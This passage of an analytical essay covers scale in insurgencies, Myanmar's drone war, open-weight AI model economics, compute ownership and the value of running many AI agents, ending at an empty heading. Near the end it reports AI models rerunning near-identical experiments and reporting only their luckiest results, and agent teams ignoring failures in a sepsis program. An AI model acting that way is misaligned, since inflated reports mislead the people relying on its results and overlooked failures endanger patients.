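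Lyall and Wilson blame mechanization for the difficulty modern armies have in defeating insurgents. Nineteenth-century armies took most of their food from local people, often by force, and in doing so learned who held power in a village and who might collaborate. A mechanized army gets fuel and spare parts from home, lives on isolated bases and has fewer infantrymen to send on patrol, so it struggles to tell insurgents from civilians. When it punishes the wrong people, it drives them to support the insurgents. Lanchester's square law assumes that soldiers can see their targets, so an army that struggles to identify insurgents gains much less from its superior firepower.

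To test this, they divided armies into four groups by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle. The table gives their estimates for 1918–2005.

| Comparison | Change in the government's chance of winning | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most mechanized army instead of least | −50% | −89% to −7% |
| Insurgents with both foreign aid and a refuge abroad instead of neither | −87% | −119% to −52% |
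| Foreign occupier instead of home government | −59% | −86% to −27% |

A chance of winning cannot fall by more than 100%, so the intervals are only approximate. The estimate for mechanization is also very imprecise, and it is smaller than the one for foreign support. More directly relevant to size, the study also found that a state's share of the world's military and economic resources was associated with victory over insurgents before 1918, but not significantly afterwards.

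The data still have some selection bias. They include only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, which leaves out revolts that a government crushed quickly. Lyall and Wilson also think they have undercounted nineteenth-century insurgencies, especially where the government wiped out the rebels and their society. Adding the missing cases would make the decline in government victories look even steeper.

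Critics dispute the explanation more than the decline itself. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, rejects explanations based on how armies are organized and looks for the cause in colonial history. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, studied conflicts between 1989 and 2016 and found no clear relationship between how mechanized an army was and how many civilians it killed, though one might expect mechanized armies to kill more if they cannot identify insurgents. Rebels did kill more civilians when they faced a more mechanized army. Mehrl suggests that armoured vehicles make an army better at fighting but worse at gathering information, and that the two effects may cancel out in how it treats civilians.

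*Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* reports that American armoured units were associated with lower civilian casualty rates than units on foot or in lighter vehicles, but its evidence does not cover who won. Mechanization spread in the same decades as nationalism and superpower aid to rebels, so statistical controls can only partly separate their effects.

### Suicide bombing and the age of groups

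Horowitz tested his adoption-capacity theory on suicide bombing, which costs very little but is organizationally demanding, because a group has to find people willing to die and persuade its members and supporters to accept the tactic. He expected younger groups, with fewer settled habits, to adopt it more readily, and he found this pattern among 233 terrorist groups.

In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli object that a group's age is a poor measure of its flexibility, partly because of how Horowitz calculated age. They say he subtracted the founding year from 2006 even if the group had long since disappeared, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year counts as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their founders may have wanted to use the tactic from the start, in which case flexibility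 had little to do with it. Horowitz replied that his theory concerns whether a group began before or after suicide bombing first appeared in the early 1980s.

Gilli and Gilli think groups adopt suicide bombing because a stronger army makes ordinary attacks too difficult. When they added the enemy's level of mechanization to the analysis, a group's age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz objected that most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as police stations, so the number of tanks should not matter. Gilli and Gilli answered that a country with more armoured vehicles probably protects its buildings better too, but they had no data on this.

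They also found that a group's size had either no effect or a positive one, although they had expected large groups to be less flexible. The evidence that youth helped is therefore weak. Only 41 of the 233 groups adopted the tactic, so its low price was not enough to make it spread everywhere. Suicide bombers can break into a defended position, but holding it takes other fighters.

### The Houthis in the Red Sea

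The Houthis are an armed movement that controls north-western Yemen, including the capital, Sanaa. In November 2023 they began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea, which they said was in support of the Palestinians in Gaza. By January 2025 they had attacked more than 100 ships with drones and missiles, sinking two and killing four sailors.

About 26,000 ships passed through the Suez Canal in 2023, so the Houthis hit only a tiny fraction of the traffic. But shipowners and insurers responded to the risk, and many ships took the route around southern Africa, which adds around ten days between Asia and Europe. Egypt's revenue from the canal fell by about 60% in 2024. Defending the ships was also expensive, because a naval missile costing about $2 million might shoot down a drone worth a small fraction of that.

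The Houthis attacked merchant ships without a navy. They had a long coast beside a narrow strait, and Iran supplied them with missiles, drone parts and training. The United States bombed them for more than seven weeks in the spring of 2025, then agreed to a truce in which the Houthis promised to leave American ships alone. They sank two more merchant ships that July.

The Houthis gained no territory from their attacks on shipping. They had captured Sanaa in 2014 with ground troops and the help of army units loyal to a former president. Their drones and missiles, like Germany's submarines in the First World War, could make a sea route dangerous for others but not control it.

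### Myanmar's resistance and the army's answer

In Myanmar, cheap drones helped small forces take territory, at least until the army learned to counter them. The military seized power on 1 February 2021, and new armed groups joined ethnic armies that had fought it for decades. *The war from the sky* (2025), by the conflict-data organization ACLED, dates the first reported resistance drone attack to December 2021. Fighters fitted bombs to Chinese camera drones and to crop-spraying drones, which cost about $3,000 each in 2023.

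Arnold (2026) explains in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* that drones let the new groups attack outposts they could not have reached with rifles and home-made mines. But the groups lacked the ammunition, artillery and common command to capture heavily fortified towns.

Three experienced ethnic armies had more of these complements. In October 2023, after months of buying drones in China, they launched an offensive called Operation 1027. They probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs, followed up with infantry, and turned captured artillery on the next position. ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar's military capitalizes on foreign support* (2025) puts the operation's gains at 28 towns. By the end of 2024, resistance groups held more than 40% of Myanmar's territory, according to Arnold.

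The army copied its enemies and bought 2,000 to 3,000 crop-spraying drones from China in mid-2024. Ukraine's factories can make that many smaller drones in a few hours. The army created a drone directorate that July and distributed Russian and Chinese jammers. ACLED reports that the new jammers blocked four frequency channels up to a kilometre away, while most resistance drones could use only three. One small group lost seven drones to jamming and went back to fighting on the ground.

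China also restricted exports of drones and parts to the resistance in late 2024, at the military's request. By mid-2025 a crop-spraying drone cost about $6,250, partly because smugglers had to take longer routes and the currency had lost value. Narang (2025) says the resistance adopted drones guided by fibre-optic cable to get round the jammers, while Arnold says it made no such shift even in 2025. Perhaps only a few groups were able to.

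The balance of drone attacks changed quickly. By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strike events by the resistance since the coup and over 570 by the military, about a fifth of the total. In a count to 25 February 2026, Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) attributes 40 of 55 strikes to the military, almost three-quarters. The two organizations may count differently, and ACLED leaves out strikes during battles, so the exact shares are uncertain.

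The army retook several towns and reopened highways between June and August 2025, but it did not recover most of the towns it had lost. Drones were only one reason for its gains. It had introduced conscription in February 2024 and used more than 70,000 new conscripts in its offensives. It carried out 1,134 airstrikes in the first five months of 2025, up from 640 in the same months of 2024. One of the three ethnic armies had also signed a ceasefire in January 2025, under Chinese pressure.

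The army adopted other cheap aircraft too. Its soldiers drop bombs from paramotors (motorized paragliders), mostly where the resistance lacks the ammunition to shoot them down. ACLED counted two paramotor incidents in 2024 and 353 in 2025 (The Guardian, 2026).

The contest was still changing in 2026. ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026) describes large ground offensives by the military with air and drone support. Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* (2026) reports that in September the Arakan Army, one of the three groups that launched Operation 1027, was using electronic warfare to bring down the military's drones around a besieged base. In Karen News's *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026), resistance officials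 say the army began using FPV drones near the Thai border on 7 November, after stray artillery shells had landed in Thailand.

Myanmar's army has lost control of many roads and supplies isolated garrisons by helicopter. The Midgard OSINT Review (2026), in *Myanmar's resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone*, describes how resistance forces have repeatedly attacked these helicopters since 2024 with drones that cost a few hundred dollars, though it has little confidence in the individual damage claims. Such attacks could force the army to abandon outposts it can no longer supply, but they do not stop its jets from bombing towns.

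## Open-weight AI models and the computing power to run them

An open-weight AI model is even easier to obtain than the drones that Myanmar's resistance smuggled in from China. Copying one costs almost nothing, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the most capable models that anyone can download. It can work as an agent, carrying out long tasks such as writing a program step by step. The download is free, but renting the server needed to run the model can cost $500,000 a year.

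### What a download includes

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. If the licence allows it, anyone who downloads them can run the model without asking the developer, examine it, and train it further for a new purpose. The download does not include chips, electricity, engineers or the developer's training data. When a better model appears, the owner of an old copy can use the new one only if somebody releases its weights or sells access to it.

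Some engineering skill does spread with the weights. vLLM is a free program for running models. Its developers had to redesign parts of it to suit Kimi K3's unusual structure, and they published the new version on the day the weights came out. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) also describes a small helper model that predicts several tokens ahead (short pieces of text, usually a little less than a word each) for Kimi K3 to check. The helper, which is also free, raised the speed for a single user from 118 tokens a second to 370.

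### Fitting the model into memory

A computer has to keep all of a model's parameters in fast memory while running it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes. Moonshot, its developer, stores most of them in half a byte each, so the file is about 1.56 terabytes. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 49 cards to hold the file, and serving users would require additional memory.

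AI chips have much more memory. Spheron, a cloud provider, calculates that a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has 2,304 gigabytes. Loading the model leaves 743 gigabytes for the text that each agent is working with. A server with eight of the slightly older B200 chips has 1,536 gigabytes, which is 25 too few to load the model, so an organization with B200s needs two servers.

Kimi K3 does much less calculation than its size suggests. It contains 896 "experts", which are separate blocks of parameters, but uses only 16 of them for each token. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, 104 billion parameters are active at a time, just under 4% of the total. The server still has to hold all the experts, because different tokens use different ones.

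### What it costs to run agents

Renting one B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to a market index cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that rate, eight cost about $58 an hour, or $504,000 for a year of continuous use.

The research firm SemiAnalysis replayed real coding sessions to measure how many agents such chips can run at once. Its *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* reports about nine simultaneous sessions on B300s when each agent gets 57 tokens a second, and about two at 154 tokens a second. The table assumes that these figures are for a single server of eight chips. It compares a small organization that rents one such server with a cloud company that devotes 100,000 of its own chips to Kimi K3. The cloud company uses GB300 racks, in which fast connections join 72 chips, and its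 costs are based on SemiAnalysis's estimate for a large owner.

| | Small organization | Large cloud company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 8, rented | 100,000, owned |
| Cost per chip-hour | $7.19 | $2.31 |
| Cost per year | $504,000 | $2.0 billion |
| Agents at once | 9 | about 157,000 |
| Cost per agent-hour | $6.39 | $1.47 |

The cloud company's agents are cheaper mainly because it pays the cost of its own chips, while the small organization pays a market rent when chips are scarce. This comparison is rough because the cost estimates date from July and the rent from November. Linked racks also produce about 1.4 times as much per chip as separate servers, so the same 100,000 chips divided among 12,500 organizations with one server each would run about 112,500 agents in total instead of 157,000. By the test used earlier for armies, this economy of scale is moderate. Most of the difference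 between nine agents and 157,000 is an advantage of size, because the company has far more chips. These figures don't measure what the extra agents can achieve.

The economy of scale comes from users sharing the work of reading the model's parameters. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* explains this with Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters. In theory, a rack of 72 chips takes about 0.87 milliseconds to read the parameters from memory. It must do this at every step, but each step can produce a token for every one of many users. Serving a hundred users with short requests takes only about 6% more time per step than serving one, so each token costs far less.

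This saving runs out at about 870 simultaneous users per rack, when calculation becomes the bottleneck. With the longer texts that agents handle, it runs out at about 130. A second full rack is no more efficient than the first, so the minimum efficient size for running such a model is roughly one busy rack. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving Kimi K3 to customers, according to the cloud provider GMI Cloud. Renting 72 B300 chips at the November price would cost $4.5 million a year, which a medium-sized company or a poor country's government could afford.

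Older chips are a poor substitute because they cost much more per token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* puts the cost per million tokens at $4.85 on Nvidia's H200, with one agent running at a time, and at 5 to 22 cents on GB300 racks, depending on speed.

A small organization can avoid running its own hardware by paying a host for each token. Thunder Compute gives Moonshot's own price as $3 per million tokens that the model reads and $15 per million that it writes. An agent writing 57 tokens a second would cost about $3 an hour for writing, and reading could easily cost more. Alibaba Cloud, Baseten, DigitalOcean and Modal worked with vLLM on running Kimi K3. Because any host can download the same weights, customers can switch if one raises its price or refuses to serve them, but switching wouldn't protect them from a general shortage of chips.

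### Who owns the chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of Google's share was in chips of its own design (Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*). Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and that their share had been falling. The five American companies therefore had about 14 times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined, a far larger lead than Britain had over Germany in 1914, when it had 2.2 times Germany's warship tonnage.

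These estimates are based on chip sales and don't capture every owner, but evidence from individual sites is consistent with them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

Owners rent some of this compute to others. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the best closed models, rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working supply at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. Much of the rest could run open-weight models if its owners found that profitable. But the leading developers' share may be growing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared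 with $433 million in all of 2023.

### How far open models trail the best closed ones

When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it performed nearly as well as the best closed models available to the public. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, it scored 67.5, against 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored slightly higher than both on BrowseComp, a test of web searching. On the difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam, without tools, it scored 43.5, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol but ten points behind Claude Fable 5. A few of its wins were less impressive than they look, including one on a long programming test in which Claude Fable 5 had switched to a fallback on 35% of the tasks.

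The gap looks somewhat larger on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. Kimi K2.6 scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and eight points below GPT-5.5, from April 2026. That puts it at least eight months behind. The closed models have also improved since Kimi K3's release, and by November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index.

Smaller open models lag further behind the frontier than larger ones but need far less hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. An organization that can wait a year may therefore need only a gaming computer to run a model as capable as today's best, although it will be able to run only a few copies at once.

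### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, but Chinese companies could still use them over the internet in data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

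The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022. Linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by spreading its chips across them. Operators of data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence to continue.

An actor could run Kimi K3 for a modest number of users without reaching the limit, but serving millions of people or training a successor would be much harder. The same rule formally abolished an earlier control on exporting certain model weights, which the government had said in 2025 it would not enforce. American policy now restricts the costly computing power that models need more tightly than the models themselves.

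A week after the rule took effect, unnamed people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas compute.

Chinese developers face other obstacles besides the chip rule. Another of them, Z.AI, had already missed its November target for a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source partly blamed the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic use against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The chip rule could push the release into 2027. Z.AI has released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, better design has made up for some of the missing hardware.

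Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the leading American systems despite the company's comparatively limited resources, but also reports allegations that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia chips and improperly extracted capabilities from American models. If the allegations are true, Kimi K3 is weaker evidence that a developer can keep up with much less compute than the large companies have.

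Existing copies of Kimi K3 will keep working whatever happens to Moonshot. But small organizations can download a new model of this quality only if a developer with a lot of compute trains one and chooses to release it.

### Falling prices help small and large users

Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a task that costs 30 cents today would cost between about 3 cents and a thirtieth of a cent next year.

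The rate also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found prices falling 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on a harder one. All of these figures hold performance constant, so a user who always wants the newest model may see no fall in price.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why falling costs need not reduce the lead of the largest developers. They write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on training compute and f improves over time through better chips and better algorithms. This has two results:

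- The access effect: a given level of performance takes less money, so more actors can reach it.
- The performance effect: a given amount of money buys better performance, for large developers as well as small ones.

Suppose that one developer spends $100 million on each model and another spends $1 million, and that training becomes ten times as efficient each year. After two years, the small developer can train a model that would have cost $100 million at the start, but the large developer can train one that would have cost $10 billion. The small developer still has only a hundredth of the large developer's effective compute. In practice, large developers have also increased their spending faster than others and kept some of their improvements secret, which widens the gap.

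The lead matters less where performance has a ceiling. Software has recognized handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing. The lead matters more where actors compete directly, because even a small advantage can decide who wins. Pilz et al. give trading and law as examples, and war would be another.

Their model describes training, a cost that others avoid when an AI model's weights are released, but the same reasoning applies to inference. If costs for both users in the table fell ninefold in a year, the slow end of Epoch AI's range, the small organization could run 81 agents of the same quality for the same money, and the cloud company about 1.4 million. The ratio between them would not change. This would be enough for an organization with work for only 80 agents, but one competing with the cloud company would be no closer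 to catching up.

A shortage of chips could also slow the access effect. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while several rough measures of demand were growing about tenfold. It expected the price of using large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. By November capacity was growing faster, at least for agents, having increased 4.6-fold in a year. Yet B300 chips still rented for more than twice the highest price in SemiAnalysis's summer cost model, $3.00 an hour (SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*).

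### Who gains from open weights

A group of technology companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) on 24 July 2026, as the American government was considering restrictions on Chinese models. They argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. They say customers can also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one provider, and that competition among more developers and hosts lowers prices and keeps the gains from being "concentrated in a few hands." They accept that a developer cannot control weights after releasing them, but argue that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too.

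*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 signatories, including Google, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI but not Anthropic. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules against open weights would favour closed systems at home and let other countries lead in open ones.

The opposing argument is that open weights shift power to whoever owns compute. When everyone has the same model, having it gives nobody an advantage, and the number of copies an actor can run matters more. A cloud company that had chips but no first-rate model of its own gets one free and can immediately run it on a scale that no start-up can match.

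The list of signatories gives this argument some support. Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave rent them out, so free models are good for their business. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the companies' support was genuine. A commercial motive does not make the letter wrong. However, the letter also asks policymakers to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, who would not have enough with the weights alone.

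The two sides compare the small user with different rivals. Open weights strengthen that user's position relative to the developer of a closed model, who can no longer cut off access or set the price alone. But the user may fall further behind a large owner of compute, who can now run the same model on 100,000 chips. Open weights therefore seem to spread capability widely while making its use more unequal. How much power this gives the owners of compute depends on whether they compete for customers and on what governments do, since a government can order a few large companies to refuse service much more easily than it can recall published weights.

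### If inference becomes the main expense

The philosopher Toby Ord suggests in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that there may be more room for smaller AI companies if most of the additional compute goes into letting models reason for longer rather than into training them. AI models have been like software, expensive to develop and cheap to supply to one more customer, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. This tends to leave only a few companies in the industry. Longer reasoning also improves a model's answers, but it costs money every time somebody uses the model.

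In a hypothetical example, two companies each spend $1 billion on training. One has 100 million customers, the other has 10 million, and inference costs $10 per customer. The average cost per customer is $20 for the larger company and $110 for the smaller one, which is 450% higher. If inference instead costs $1,000 per customer, the averages are $1,010 and $1,100, and the smaller company's is only about 9% higher.

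The same change would make open weights less valuable. Users who download a model avoid the cost of training, which would now be a small part of the total, but they still have to pay for inference. Ord also expects users with more money to get better answers. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference. Heavier inference would therefore weaken an economy of scale among the companies that sell AI, but give larger users a greater advantage over smaller ones.

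Ord's argument is weaker if developers use the extra inference during training, for example to generate better data for the next model. The cost is then fixed again, and the company with the most customers can spread it over the most users. Falling prices also work against the change. Even a ninefold fall each year would cancel a hundredfold increase in inference in little more than two years, unless developers kept increasing it.

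Smaller companies would still need chips, but they can rent them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The industry could therefore have more AI developers even as ownership of compute became more concentrated.

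## What more copies of the same AI model buy

An organization that rents one server can run nine agents on Kimi K3, while a cloud company with 100,000 chips can run about 157,000. If the work divides into separate jobs, such as translating a million documents, an actor with a hundred times as many agents can do a hundred times as much. If the work needs only one answer, most of the extra agents may be redundant. But if two rivals are racing to find that answer, the one with a hundred times as many agents will usually find it first.

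### Repeated attempts

Suppose that a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that a correct answer is easy to recognize. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that all of them fail.

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
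| 0.05 | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

When p is 0.05, the smaller actor almost always succeeds, so the larger one gains very little from its extra attempts. When p is 0.001, the larger actor is about ten times as likely to succeed. In the last row it is 95 times as likely to succeed, but it will still probably fail. Scale therefore matters most for problems that 100 attempts probably won't solve but 10,000 probably will.

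The smaller actor can also succeed by waiting. If it makes 100 attempts a day at a problem with a p of 0.001, it will need about ten days on average, while an actor making 10,000 a day will almost certainly succeed on the first day. The larger actor will find the answer first about 99% of the time, which is what the contest formula gives when m = 1. A hundred small actors that shared their discoveries would do just as well, so independent attempts give a larger actor an advantage but no economy of scale.

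### Diminishing returns

Real problems vary in difficulty, so applying the formula to their average p gives too optimistic a result. Suppose half the problems in a set have a p of 0.1 and the other half a p of 0.0001. The average is about 0.05, for which the formula gives a 99.4% success rate after 100 attempts. But 100 attempts would solve nearly all the easy problems and 1% of the hard ones, or about half of the total. Even 10,000 attempts would solve only 82%.

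*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) show that when problems vary widely in difficulty, the share left unsolved after n attempts can fall as a power law, n^−α. If α is 0.3, halving the failures takes ten times as many attempts, and a hundred times as many attempts still leave a quarter of the original failures. The model may also be unable to solve some problems, no matter how many attempts it makes.

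In 2024, Brown and colleagues tested a coding model on a set of real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each, and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The same year, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, so the extra compute only about halved its failure rate.

Such results are hard to extrapolate. If a model fails at a problem 100 times, it might succeed once in 10,000 attempts, or it might never succeed. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that adding problems to a test does not remove this uncertainty. A state deciding whether to buy a hundred times more compute may therefore not know what it would gain.

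A better model can make the extra attempts unnecessary. Reaching a 99% chance of at least one success takes about 4,600 attempts if each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, but only 90 if each has a 5% chance. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of software tasks that models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. An actor with more chips may therefore keep its advantage on any particular task only briefly, although it can move on to harder ones. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that, on short programming problems, models trained with more compute gain more from each increase in attempts. An actor with both the best model and the most chips would therefore succeed more often per attempt and gain more from making extra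 attempts.

An actor can also spend compute on letting each agent reason for longer. Extra copies do not speed up this reasoning, because a model writes each token after reading the ones before it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a service that runs at up to 2.5 times the usual speed for double the price, so a rich user can finish a long chain of reasoning faster, but far less than a hundred times faster.

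### When nobody can check the answer

A thousand attempts at a password are useful because the right one opens the lock. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that when there is no such test, users have to combine the answers, for example by taking a vote.

Voting helps only if the model tends to be right. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time. A majority of 101 independent answers will be right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, and adding copies makes the result worse. Copies of one model also tend to share mistakes, so their votes are not fully independent.

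### Large proofs by teams of agents

Formal proofs suit large teams of agents. In a language such as Lean, a computer checks every step, and a long proof divides into thousands of smaller statements that different agents can prove at the same time.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the cost at list prices at about $300,000. A mathematician working on the same task had a five-year grant of £1 million.

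The agents needed coordination software as well as compute. According to Anthropic, the agents in the early attempts lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which. Small users can benefit from such software too. With three personal subscriptions and the same platform, Anthropic researchers formalized a lesser result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days.

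In November Anthropic repeated the Fermat proof with 1,000 agents and a newer model. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents took 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the original time, and used a third as many tokens. The team had more than ten times as many agents as the first team but wrote only about three times as many tokens an hour. The rest of the speed-up came from needing fewer tokens, partly because the model was newer and the agents reused 47 lemmas from the first proof.

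The larger team also needed more equipment. When agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart, so each of the 1,000 agents got its own virtual machine.

The company Axiom took on a much longer proof, the roughly 15,000-page classification of finite simple groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, credits 31 people. The agents still had to be supplemented by expensive skilled staff, though the original proof had taken about 100 mathematicians several decades.

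Another team, based mainly at Tsinghua University, has formalized part of the same classification. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that working in parallel made the team's system 4.2 times as fast. One network of 30,298 statements contained a chain of 458 in which each depended on the one before. If every statement took equally long to prove, an unlimited number of agents could be at most about 66 times as fast as one, because they would have to prove those 458 in order.

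OpenAI used many more agents on an open problem, and in September 2026 it proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem and that the work cost "millions of dollars". According to OpenAI's figures, quoted by Willison, the agents found the answer in about 88 hours and used some 130 billion output tokens on it. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, those tokens would cost $6.5 million.

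The table shows how long the organization with nine agents and the company with 157,000 would take to write as many tokens, at 57 tokens a second per agent. These times don't account for differences between models, and they hold only if the work divides perfectly.

| Proof | Output tokens | Nine agents | 157,000 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fermat, November | 2 billion | 45 days | 4 minutes |
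| Fermat, September | 6 billion | 135 days | 11 minutes |
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion | 8 years | 4 hours |

The times in the last column are unrealistically short, because some steps can't start until others finish. The small organization's times are more informative. Such an organization could repeat the Fermat proof if it were patient, but an effort on the scale of Navier–Stokes would take so long that better models would probably overtake it.

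Scale may not have been the only way to solve Navier–Stokes. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Buckmaster and Alpöge had already shown a similar breakdown in the related Euler equations, and that OpenAI's proof used a similar method. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of their progress, and OpenAI denied the rumours about the proof's origins. Either way, two people with a good idea seem to have been close to the same result. But Alpöge works at Anthropic, so the pair may have had enough compute.

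### Teams that check less

Adding agents can also make the work worse. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points.

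Agents in teams were less likely to look for failures in the whole system and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as somebody else's. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead who could change any part of the program.

The task forced agents to choose between catching sepsis and saving money, so the gap partly reflects different priorities rather than lower ability. The gap also varied widely, and for two of the five models it was about five points or less. Still, an actor that replaces one agent with nine can't assume the team will behave like a more powerful version of that agent.

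Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have more trouble working as long-lived equals without a clear hierarchy. Horowitz's organizational capital, the ability to change how a force works, may therefore matter for AI agents as it did for armies.

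### Expensive experiments

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether two AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments and reported the luckiest results. With normally distributed noise, the best of 20 runs of a useless method scores on average almost two standard deviations above the method's true level, and the best of 100 scores about two and a half above it. A larger budget can therefore produce more convincing false results unless somebody independently repeats the winning experiment.

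Owen and Bye tested only one invention, so they cannot show what a hundred times the budget would have achieved. But if each serious attempt costs thousands of dollars, 1,000 attempts cost millions, and small actors drop out much sooner than they would if ideas were cheap to test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise contrasts the easily verified tasks on which agents make progress with the more open-ended work that research requires.

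### Military uses

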